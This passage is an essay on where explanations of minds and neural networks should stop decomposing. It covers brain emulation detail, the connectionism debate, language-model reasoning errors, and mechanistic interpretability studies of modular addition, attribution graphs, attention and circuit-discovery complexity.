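Researchers who hope to copy a brain into software need an actual answer. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal causes and effects at some level of description. The distinction resembles Pylyshyn's between weak and strong equivalence. An emulation can ignore finer detail only if there is "scale separation", meaning that what happens at a larger or slower scale is not sensitive to the specifics of what happens below it. (This is closely related to closure, which a level has when its own states predict its future as well as finer detail does.)

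Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a program that lets a PC play Nintendo games. The program has to reproduce the console's operations on bits, but not its circuits or the quality of its silicon. Turbulent fluids can't be separated into levels this way, so predicting their large movements requires simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if the brain were like this, emulating it would be infeasible.

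They list eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most participants chose levels 4 to 6. Level 4 consists of networks of spiking neurons, level 5 adds ion channels and electrical currents, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolic chemicals. Two people were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that the states or locations of protein complexes might be necessary, at least at first. The participants already took the project seriously, so their opinions are not much evidence about the brain. Randal Koene, who attended, later complained in MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the workshop's report had concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and had not addressed how to work out what an unknown system is doing. Koene considers this fundamental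 to choosing a level of detail.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call the question unresolved and say that only modelling and experiment can settle it. Estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain reflect this uncertainty. In 2008 they ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe the requirements as "radically uncertain". Their definition of a minimal emulation requires a complete map of the connections, neurons divided into compartments, interacting systems of neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond), and connections that grow and disappear. The definition covers only what should count as an emulation, and they say that meeting it would not guarantee accuracy.

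The cost of detail rises steeply:

| Model of a neuron | What it includes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One changing voltage and a threshold | As few as 4–40 operations per simulated millisecond |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Sodium and potassium channels | A few hundred to over 1,000 operations per simulated millisecond |
| Multi-compartment | Separate sections of the cell, such as dendrites | Rises with the number of sections; two to five may often be enough |
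| Molecular dynamics | Individual atoms | A few microseconds of activity at most |

Ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close, so researchers cannot run an atom-by-atom model of a neuron for long enough to see what a simpler model gets wrong. They have to compare simpler models with living animals instead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its behaviours, and that models of the whole fruit-fly brain predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Most brain models leave out neuromodulation, so their successes are evidence that some functions don't depend on all of the chemistry. This fits Cao's optimism about narrow capacities, but the successes are much weaker evidence about everything else a fly does.

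Recordings alone may not settle the matter, because many different settings of a model can fit the same activity, so Zanichelli and colleagues also want researchers to stimulate and silence particular neurons. They recommend a "detail-first" strategy in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, in which researchers collect data on structure, molecules and activity from the same individuals and use it to find out which details a faithful model needs. A model that ignored a whole class of molecules but still responded correctly to new disturbances would be evidence against the claim that computation in these animals is inseparable from its chemistry.

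However, the result would not tell psychologists where to stop decomposing. An emulation has to reproduce everything a brain does, including things nobody has thought to ask about, while a theory of memory search has to include only what affects the search. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that researchers could know all the brain's components and interactions without understanding how these produce intelligence.

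The experiments may not reveal a sharp line either. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) note that errors grow gradually as modellers merge the compartments of a simulated neuron, and that there is no established rule for how many compartments are enough. They propose testing an emulated person on a wide range of skills and comparing the results with the original's. They expect different people to accept different amounts of error, depending partly on what they can afford.

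## Whether neural networks describe cognition or its implementation

A theory of the mind can leave out much of the detail that a brain emulation needs. In the 1980s, psychologists and philosophers disagreed about whether it could also leave out neural networks. Some researchers had begun to model memory and language with networks of simple units, an approach called connectionism. Critics replied that these models show at most how a brain might carry out mental operations, so psychologists could stop decomposing the mind before they reached the level of networks.

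The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had proposed a model of memory with distributed representations, in which each remembered item is a pattern of activation across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Donald Broadbent commented on this work in *A question of levels* (1985). *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1985) reports that he conceded that memory is probably distributed but thought this mattered only at the level of implementation. In his view, psychology was about what the mind computes, so psychological evidence was irrelevant to the model. He added that anything a distributed system can compute, a system with a separate place for each memory can compute too.

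Rumelhart and McClelland answered that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level, the algorithm. Two sorting procedures can be weakly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, meaning that they give the same output for the same input, even though one slows down much more as the lists get longer. Psychologists mostly measure such differences, for example in how long a task takes or how noise affects performance.

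One rival to distributed models was John Morton's model of word recognition, in which a detector called a logogen collects evidence for a word. People recognise a word more easily if they have met it recently, but the benefit can depend on whether they heard or read it, and even on its format. Theorists had responded by adding more logogens for the same word. In a distributed model, any change that alters the pattern of activation should affect the benefit, so theorists don't have to decide whether a word has one logogen, three or "two and a half".

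This is a claim about behaviour, so Broadbent was wrong to say that psychological evidence could not bear on the model. But the evidence did not clearly favour the model. Broadbent pointed out that a logogen theorist could locate the effect in the pathway leading to the logogen, and Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that the two kinds of model would be hard to tell apart. They also argued, correctly, that two models can make the same predictions without one being an implementation of the other.

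### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a more ambitious case against networks. They count a level as cognitive if its states represent things in the world, and most network models meet this condition, because their designers specify what the units or patterns stand for. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore treat these models as theories of cognition, and argue as follows:

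1. Thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. Structured symbols explain this. If the first thought has parts that stand for John, loving and Mary, the second needs only the same parts in a different arrangement.
3. A network either has symbols with this structure, and operations that respond to it, or lacks them.
4. If it lacks them, it cannot explain why thought is systematic.
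5. If it has them, it merely implements a symbol system.
6. So networks offer no adequate alternative to the theory that people think in structured symbols.

*Systematicity redux* presents steps 4 and 5 as a dilemma: connectionists either fail to explain systematicity or fail to offer an alternative.

The fourth step depends on the difference between a unit and its label. Suppose a network has one unit labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and that activating the first tends to activate the second. The label "A" is part of the label "A and B", but neither unit is part of the other. The units are connected only because of the network's training, which could have connected the "A and B" unit to a different unit instead. Similarly, a network could have a unit for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".

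Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued from productivity, the ability in principle to understand an unlimited number of sentences. Adding tape to a Turing machine leaves its program unchanged, whereas adding units to a network changes the machine itself. Rumelhart and McClelland doubted that people have this ability, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and noted that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat. The argument from systematicity avoids this dispute because it doesn't require anyone's abilities to be unlimited.

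Structured symbols alone do not explain systematicity, which weakens the second step. A programmer could write a symbol system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". The explanation also has to assume that the system applies the same rules to both names. A defender of symbols can reasonably add that assumption, but then a connectionist can add assumptions about how networks are built or trained.

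*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) also denies that a network must have either a symbol's structure or no structure at all. Smolensky uses Pylyshyn's suggestion of finding a network's representation of coffee by subtracting its pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee. If the units stand for simple properties, this leaves properties such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid with curved sides and bottom". But the curved shape in the last property comes from the cup. Starting with a can of coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern.

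The network's thought therefore has parts, but their boundaries are rough and their contents depend on context. The coffee patterns can still have similar effects because they resemble one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that resemblance makes systematicity possible but doesn't explain why people have it so reliably. Smolensky accepted that many difficult problems remained about how networks represent complex structures.

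### What an implementation can explain

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to networks as theories of implementation. They compared connectionists to scientists who model rocks at the level of molecules without claiming to have replaced geology. The comparison is fair, but a theory can explain things another cannot without replacing it.

Their own criterion is also a problem for the fifth step. If the units in Smolensky's example represent properties such as "hot liquid", then the level of the units is cognitive too, even if the patterns behave exactly like symbols. A psychologist who stops decomposing only where states no longer represent anything would have to continue down to the units.

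Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They distinguish two meanings of the claim that cognition is autonomous. It can mean that theorists can specify mental processes without mentioning their implementation, or that the implementation has no effect on those processes. Everyone agrees that the second claim is absurd, and Pylyshyn himself had said that implementation affects things like reliability and the results of damage.

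One such effect is on speed. Neurons are slow, so connectionists estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second has time for only about 100 steps in sequence. Chater and Oaksford consider a procedure that adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding 1 to the first, until the second reaches 0. It always gives the right answer, but adding a million to a million would take a million rounds. Most people can do this sum in under a second, so they must be using some other procedure.

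Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the 100-step limit rules out no algorithms, because neuron firings may not be the relevant steps. Chater and Oaksford answer that even if the real limit were 100 times higher, 10,000 steps would still be far too few for some algorithms. This convincingly shows that implementation can rule out algorithms, but not that the remaining ones are unlike symbol systems, since people could add numbers in the millions digit by digit, which is a symbolic procedure.

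Damage provides another example. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that a symbol system could survive damage if its memory were spread over a larger physical area. Chater and Oaksford reply that spreading out the memory is not enough. In the networks they mean, similar things have similar patterns, so damage to the representation of one fruit may cause the network to produce the name of another, such as "apricot". An arbitrary code could be spread just as widely, but damage to it need not make confusions between similar things more likely than other errors.

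Chater and Oaksford's last example is about everyday expectations. Someone who sees Fred walk past at nine each morning may expect him to buy a newspaper, but not on Christmas Day, or if he is being mugged, or if he is already reading one. Explicit rules seem to need an endless list of such exceptions. Chater and Oaksford instead describe a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions and so becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do too, because it represents the two animals with similar patterns. Storing the fact that gorillas dislike onions would override this prediction.

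Chater and Oaksford call this a toy example, and it is far simpler than working out what might distract Fred. A symbolic program could also use numerical similarities, though someone would have to supply them or find a way for the program to learn them. The example does show how a useful habit of thought might come from the way a network stores information rather than from any rule.

Fodor and Pylyshyn partly concede the general point. They suggest that people apply rules loosely because exact rules interact with varying quantities in the implementation. If so, a psychologist could stop at symbols when explaining which thoughts people can have, but would have to describe the implementation to explain some of their mistakes.

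### Symbols as approximations

Smolensky rejects the idea that neural networks merely implement symbol systems. That idea is usually modeled on a compiler, which translates a program in a high-level language such as Pascal into the more detailed instructions of assembly language. Rumelhart and McClelland noticed that the two versions match exactly because the compiler produces one from the other. Most programs that could be written directly in assembly are not translations of any Pascal program, though Pascal might describe them roughly. Since no compiler produced the brain, it may not have an exact description as a symbolic program.

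Smolensky separates the conceptual level, whose symbols stand for things people consciously think about, from a subconceptual level of units and weights. When people consciously follow rules, as beginners do, symbols can describe their thinking fairly precisely. But Smolensky thinks that most perception, fluent speech and skilled judgment are intuitive, that any description of them in symbols will be incomplete, informal or inexact, and that complete and exact laws exist only at the subconceptual level.

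One explicit stopping rule is that, to predict a system's high-level behaviour, one can ignore every level below one that has an exact description. Someone who thinks the laws of symbols are exact can stop at symbols, while Smolensky stops at units and ignores how they are implemented.

A network that Smolensky built with Mary Riley shows how a description can be inexact but still good. It answers questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some units represent whether each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same. Others represent combinations that the laws of physics allow. The connections act as "soft constraints": each pushes the network towards some combinations, but other connections can outweigh it. The units change their values hundreds of times before the network settles on an answer.

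Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always gives the correct answer, as if Ohm's law were stored in it. It settles the parts of its answer in nearly the same order as a program that applies explicit rules. But with too little time it may make mistakes, and with contradictory information it satisfies as many constraints as it can, violating Ohm's law if necessary. Its designers built in its knowledge rather than training it, so it shows only that such a system is possible.

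Smolensky compares symbols to Newtonian mechanics and units to quantum mechanics. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown ball extremely well but fail for an electron in an atom, and physicists can use quantum mechanics to work out when Newton's laws are good enough. Likewise, a theorist can stop at Ohm's law to predict the network's answers under ideal conditions, but not to predict its behavior under time pressure. Theorists can therefore stop at an approximate level only under certain conditions, and they may need the lower level to find out what those conditions are.

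The comparison also raises a problem for Smolensky's rule. Units and weights describe the network exactly, but Smolensky says they describe a brain only approximately, and that the exact description is neural. A psychologist who insisted on exactness would therefore have to go down to neurons, and perhaps to the chemistry that Cao emphasises. It would be more workable to stop at a level whose errors are small enough for the question being asked. But that rule would sometimes let psychologists stop at symbols, even if Smolensky is right about how the mind works.

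### What language models have changed

Language models make it much harder to argue that neural networks cannot handle structured thought. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) note in *Understanding Large Language Models* that nothing in the design of these models explicitly encourages them to use symbols. These models represent words as lists of numbers and learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Yet in 2025 such models performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which require combining familiar ideas in new ways.

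Some of this success may come from a method Smolensky anticipated. He suggested that a network good enough at language could remember rules in words and follow them one at a time. Today's "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before answering. A long written proof therefore shows that a network can carry out a rule-governed procedure using the steps it has written, but it is weaker evidence that the network follows rules while producing each word.

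Errors may be more informative. Ku and colleagues describe tests of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that later models have far surpassed. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. It correctly decoded messages in a simple cipher 51% of the time when the message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. The rules for counting and decoding don't depend on how likely the answer is, so describing GPT-4 as following them was at best an approximation.

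Ku and colleagues also discuss models that process images, which may report a red circle when shown a red square and a blue circle. Tracking which colour belongs to which shape is much like tracking who loves whom, and a system of structured symbols would do it automatically. But people make the same mistake when they take in several objects at once. This counts against treating systematicity as an exact law in people or networks.

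Other failures may have little to do with structure. In one test that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what the person believes is inside. GPT-3.5 could pass this test but often failed when the bag was transparent. In 2025, Pi and colleagues found that many errors of this kind disappeared when they spelled out what a transparent bag lets someone see. The models may have been able to represent the person's belief but failed to work out what the person could see.

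If networks can manage structured thought, the remaining question is whether they do it by implementing a symbol system. Researchers who apply Marr's levels to language models disagree about what would count as evidence. Ku and colleagues place circuits, the groups of connected parts that carry out particular behaviours, at the implementation level, though they add that implementation and algorithm are less distinct in neural networks. Keller and Eisenmann place circuits at the algorithmic level and single units at the implementation level.

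Keller and Eisenmann's main example comes from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first arrives at Texas and then at Austin. They call this two-step symbolic reasoning. But researchers found the steps by looking for patterns of activity across many units, and Smolensky would also expect an approximate symbolic description to pick out such patterns. To choose between these interpretations, researchers would need to know how well the same two steps predict the model's answers about other cities, including its mistakes.

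Language models also show that Smolensky's rule is about prediction rather than explanation. A model's weights are enough to calculate its response to a prompt but do not explain it, just as the wiring diagram of the MOS 6502 does not explain the chip's behavior. Smolensky also expected science to need more than the lower level. He wrote that even if a speaker's knowledge of a language is a huge set of connection strengths, the science of language should consist, as far as possible, of laws that people can put into words.

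## What circuit analyses of neural networks leave unopened

Describing Claude 3.5 Haiku as going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin treats each move as a single step and leaves out the many calculations within it. Every circuit analysis treats some groups of calculations as single steps, so researchers have to choose primitives, whether or not they discuss the choice. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define a circuit as a minimal subgraph of a network that performs a given task, but note that the parts researchers analyse vary from study to study, ranging from single units to whole layers.

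The networks in question are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is the residual stream. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare it to a shared memory, because each layer reads from it and adds to it rather than overwriting it. Two kinds of component do the adding:

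- An attention head moves information between tokens. One part of the head determines how much to draw on each earlier token (its attention pattern), and another determines what to copy from them.
- A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, contains ordinary units and works on one token at a time. In the examples below, its activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0.

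The model finally turns the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP units, to add modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and soon memorised them, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could also add nearly all the other pairs.

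In Nanda and colleagues' account, the network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. On a circle with frequency 14, the number a is 14a/113 of a turn from the start. If we ignore whole turns, 100 is at 44/113 and 20 is at 54/113. These add up to 98/113, which is the position of 7.

The network represents a position on a circle by its sine and cosine rather than by the angle itself. If w is the angle between one number and the next (2π × 14/113 in this case), the procedure for adding a and b is as follows:

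1. The embedding, a table that gives the network's starting list for each number, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of w(a+b). For the cosine, the relevant identity is cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the final weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
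4. The network does this for several circles and adds up the scores. The answer with the highest total wins.

One circle would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 15 is right next to the correct answer, 7, and scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the two are almost opposite each other, so 15 scores −0.99. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 15 would score about 1.4.

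Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They also replaced the activations of 433 MLP units with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency. The error rose by only 3%, and the accuracy did not change.

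This is strong evidence about what the MLP produces, but it does not explain how. The identity in step 2 requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb). An MLP unit only adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, and neither operation multiplies one input by another. Attention heads can do some multiplication, but Nanda and colleagues credited step 2 to the heads and the MLP together, which left the MLP's part unexplained.

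### Inside the MLP

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out what the MLP does in a closely related network. Their network added modulo 59, and they fixed its attention to average the information about the two numbers. The average of two points on a circle lies midway between them, so its direction gives the angle w(a+b)/2. The answer requires w(a+b), so the MLP has to double the angle.

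For a given frequency, each unit has its own offset, φ. The unit's input is roughly proportional to cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), and ReLU removes the negative values. The weight from the unit to the score for answer c is roughly proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The offset on the way out is therefore almost exactly twice the offset on the way in. The units' offsets are also spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral, or the area under a curve:

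∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each unit supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the total area is proportional to the score in step 3. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the rectangles' total area was within 3–5% of the true integral. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and in 100 of them every unit had the matching input and output frequencies this account requires.

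Opening the MLP also explained why the network's scores don't weaken as expected for some pairs of numbers. If two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and gives almost no direction, so the scores for that pair should be weak. But a formula without this weakness explained 98% of the variation in the scores, compared with 86% for a formula with it. Yip and colleagues found that the units also respond slightly to twice their main frequency, and that this second response raises the correct answer's score for pairs where the main response fails.

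As a description of the MLP's inputs and outputs, the first explanation is coarser than the integral but still correct. As a list of steps, the identity is wrong for Yip and colleagues' network, where nothing multiplies cos(wa) by cos(wb). In Pylyshyn's terms, the identity is only weakly equivalent to what the MLP does, because it gives the same answers by different steps.

Nanda and colleagues' own network might have been different, because its attention heads could learn their patterns. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared networks with learned and fixed attention on addition modulo 59. In both kinds of network, the inputs to the MLP units, before ReLU, formed a filled disc, which is what adding the two points produces. If attention had added the angles, the inputs would have formed a circle. Moisescu-Pareja and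 colleagues conclude that angle-adding before the MLP is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice. Learned attention therefore does not seem to remove the need to explain the MLP.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a coarser description, comparing the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. At frequency 14, the best candidates for 100 + 20 are 7 and its neighbours on that circle, 15 and 112, and the other frequencies eliminate the neighbours. This description covers networks of several designs, and it correctly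 predicts that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Anyone who started with the integral in one network's MLP could easily miss what the networks have in common.

The circles also appear in larger networks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes later studies that found numbers represented on several circles in general-purpose models, even when the models were doing ordinary addition. One such model, Llama-3.1-8B, uses the same base-10 mechanism to add numbers and to work out which month comes six months after August.

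Yip and colleagues also judge whether opening a box was worthwhile by how much computation it takes to check that a description of the MLP holds for every possible input. Running their MLP on all 3,481 pairs of numbers takes around 228 million operations, ignoring constant factors. They count this as no understanding, because it would work just as well on a network that nobody had explained. Checking a good description should take little more than one look at each weight and each input, or about 69,000 operations.

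The integral let Yip and colleagues check the MLP with this little computation, but they could guarantee only that the error was below 48–70%, depending on the frequency, when it was really 3–5%. Much of the difference arises because the errors from rectangles being too crowded in one place and too sparse in another partly cancel out. Yip and colleagues had no efficient way to calculate by how much, so a small part of their own analysis remains a black box.

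### Attention heads as primitives

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks out the indirect object of a sentence. For example, after "When Anna and Tom left the party, Tom handed the keys to", the obvious next word is "Anna". They found a circuit of interacting attention heads that performs this task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this work and the study of modular addition among those that extended circuit analysis from images to language.

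A diagram of attention heads can show that one head attends to "Anna" and copies information from it to the end of the sentence. It doesn't show what about "Anna" made the head attend to it, or what form the copied information took. Stopping at heads is close to Palmer and Kimchi's strategy of hardware primitives. Like the physics student with a sealed box, researchers know beforehand that the model contains attention heads, and they can remove any one of them to see what happens.

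But unlike a resistor, which does the same simple thing in every circuit, a head can have many unrelated roles in different texts. This is one reason why *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looked for smaller parts. Ablating heads can also be misleading because, as Hu and colleagues note, later components may partly make up for a missing head, to a degree that varies with the input. A head, like one of two kidneys, can therefore belong to the mechanism even if removing it changes little.

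There is also evidence that heads are too fine a level for some purposes. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's overall algorithm stayed fairly constant as models trained or grew larger, even when different components carried it out. An explanation of how language models in general find an indirect object might therefore do better to describe the algorithm than the heads, which are still relevant to someone studying a particular model.

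### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use learned features as their primitives, where a feature is an internal pattern, not a property of the input. To find features, they train an auxiliary network to imitate a model's MLPs while using only a few of its own features at a time. This network, called a cross-layer transcoder, is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The largest one they trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

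When the best transcoder for a small 18-layer model replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts, though the researchers had left out the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from that of the MLPs. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values in the original model, and fix some factors that rescale the residual stream. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph.

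In one example, the prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with an N, and the model continues with "DAG". In the graph's three main paths, the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying their first letter in the right position, and these features activate another for saying "DAG". "National" has little effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences which words the attention heads attend to, which the graph cannot show.

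Because the corrected version adds the error terms and holds attention fixed, it gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. This match is therefore no evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether they do by making the same changes to both and comparing the effects. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences built up over further layers.

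The error terms are unintended gaps in the analysis. They influence features in the graph, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt, and the rest started from error terms. Another prompt disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers could not tell how the model recognised the request.

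Cross-layer transcoders also merge steps on purpose. When a prompt pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, a graph that uses a separate transcoder for each layer contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduces this chain to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the model does strengthen its representation of Copenhagen step by step, the simpler graph shows the wrong steps.

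### Why the model looks where it does

Holding attention fixed makes some attribution graphs useless. Suppose a text mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly traces this to the earlier word "Sally". But it doesn't explain the interesting part, which is why the model drew on that word and not another.

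Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) decomposed the attention calculation itself in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head calculates how strongly one token should draw on another by multiplying numbers from the first token by numbers from the second. If each token's numbers are a sum of features, the product splits into one term for each pair of features, just as (p + q)(r + s) splits into pr + ps + qr + qs. The largest terms show which pairs of features led the first token to draw on the second.

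For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found two stages. Some heads pair features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt", and so record on the word "Sally" that it follows "Aunt". When "Aunt" appears again, other heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which leads them to "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues kept this second group of heads from detecting the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the word "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

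They also examined a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the model answered "B" because it drew on the letter B. The new method found heads that attend to a feature marking the correct answer, which was active on 1945. Weakening this feature on 1945 and adding it to another option shifted the model's answer.

Some of the attention step is still unexplained. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so the attention one token receives also depends on the scores of all the others. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important cases in which a feature turns attention away from a token. To track which heads carried each effect, they also had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, the effects that pass through the MLPs are no longer simple sums, and an explanation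 of them may hold only for the prompt studied.

### The rules in practice

Yip and colleagues come closest to stating a stopping rule. The others mostly reveal theirs by what they did.

| Analysis | Primitives | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Trigonometric operations | Stop at operations that are already well understood |
| Yip and colleagues | Single units' contributions to an integral | Open a box if this makes the description cheaper to check |
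| Indirect-object circuit | Attention heads | Stop at known parts of the system |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Learned features | Stop at parts that people can interpret |
| Kamath and colleagues | Pairs of features | Open a box if it hides what needs explaining |

The last rule, which Machamer, Darden and Craver's remark about anomalies suggested, worked well here. The researchers left attention alone until they had prompts for which the graph plainly left out what mattered, and these prompts also let them check whether the finer analysis had helped. The rule is pluralist, since a graph that is useless for "Aunt Sally" may be adequate for the acronym.

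Interpretability to people is a weaker reason to stop, because a part with a convincing label can be narrower than the label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all of them. A feature that looked like it was for saying "during" covered only some of the contexts in which the model says it. They often had to group related features by hand to reach the level they cared about.

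None of these primitives clearly belongs to a functional architecture in Pylyshyn's sense, where the basic operations stay the same from task to task. Kamath and colleagues name heads for what they do on one prompt and do not expect them to do only that on other prompts. A head's weights stay the same across prompts, so it performs a fixed operation, but "copy the aunt's name" does not describe that operation. What the operation achieves depends on the context, as with McClamrock's register.

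### The smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find minimal circuits in MLPs, with single units as the parts. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed.

The "smallest" circuit can mean a minimal one, from which no unit or group of units can be removed without spoiling the output, or the one with the fewest units. Suppose that unit A can produce the right output alone, and that B and C can produce it only together. The circuit containing B and C is minimal, but the circuit containing only A has fewer units. A researcher who tries removing units one at a time, and leaves out each one the output doesn't need, will end up with B and C if she tries A first, and with A alone if she tries B first. The result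 may not even be minimal, because when two units cancel each other out, removing either one may spoil the output although removing both would not.

Trying every combination would avoid these problems, but 512 units have about 10<sup>154</sup> combinations. Adolfi and colleagues prove there is probably no good shortcut. Even for a single input, finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case without the time growing explosively as networks get larger. The problem remains hard even if the network is shallow, or if we accept a circuit that is guaranteed to be nearly as small as possible. Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is harder still, because checking a candidate may require going through every input. That is possible for 12,769 pairs of numbers but not for every text someone might type.

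These results concern the worst case. Trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far points the other way. For a single input, researchers could translate the problem into a standard logic problem for which good solvers exist. It is still unknown how hard it is to find a circuit of any size that is minimal in the weaker sense, like B and C.

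Adolfi and colleagues also identify a more modest goal that is easy to reach, which is to find a "quasi-minimal" circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient for a given input and contains at least one unit known to be indispensable, but it may include any number of superfluous ones. They suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one, gets interesting results because it is well suited to finding such circuits. Researchers who use this kind of method can say that their circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs they tested, but usually not that every part is needed or that no smaller circuit exists.

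Researchers could seldom follow a rule that told them to stop at the smallest circuit, and they would seldom know whether they had followed it. They would also have to decide how much of the behaviour the circuit must preserve. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' graph scored 0.87 for completeness with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27, and nothing in the graph determines which score is high enough.

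*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) had already connected similar results to the debate over whether to study minds through their implementation or their functions. The results make it less attractive to start from the smallest physical parts and work upwards, but they don't show that the functional approach will find the right operations. Researchers could not use minimality to choose between the two approaches anyway. Minimality is a criterion for which parts to keep once they have decided what counts as a part, so the same model may contain both a minimal circuit of heads and a minimal circuit of units. If anything, the difficulty of searching favours large parts, because ten of them have only 1,024 combinations, and that would be true however the network was organised.

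## Whether a neural network has one correct set of smallest parts

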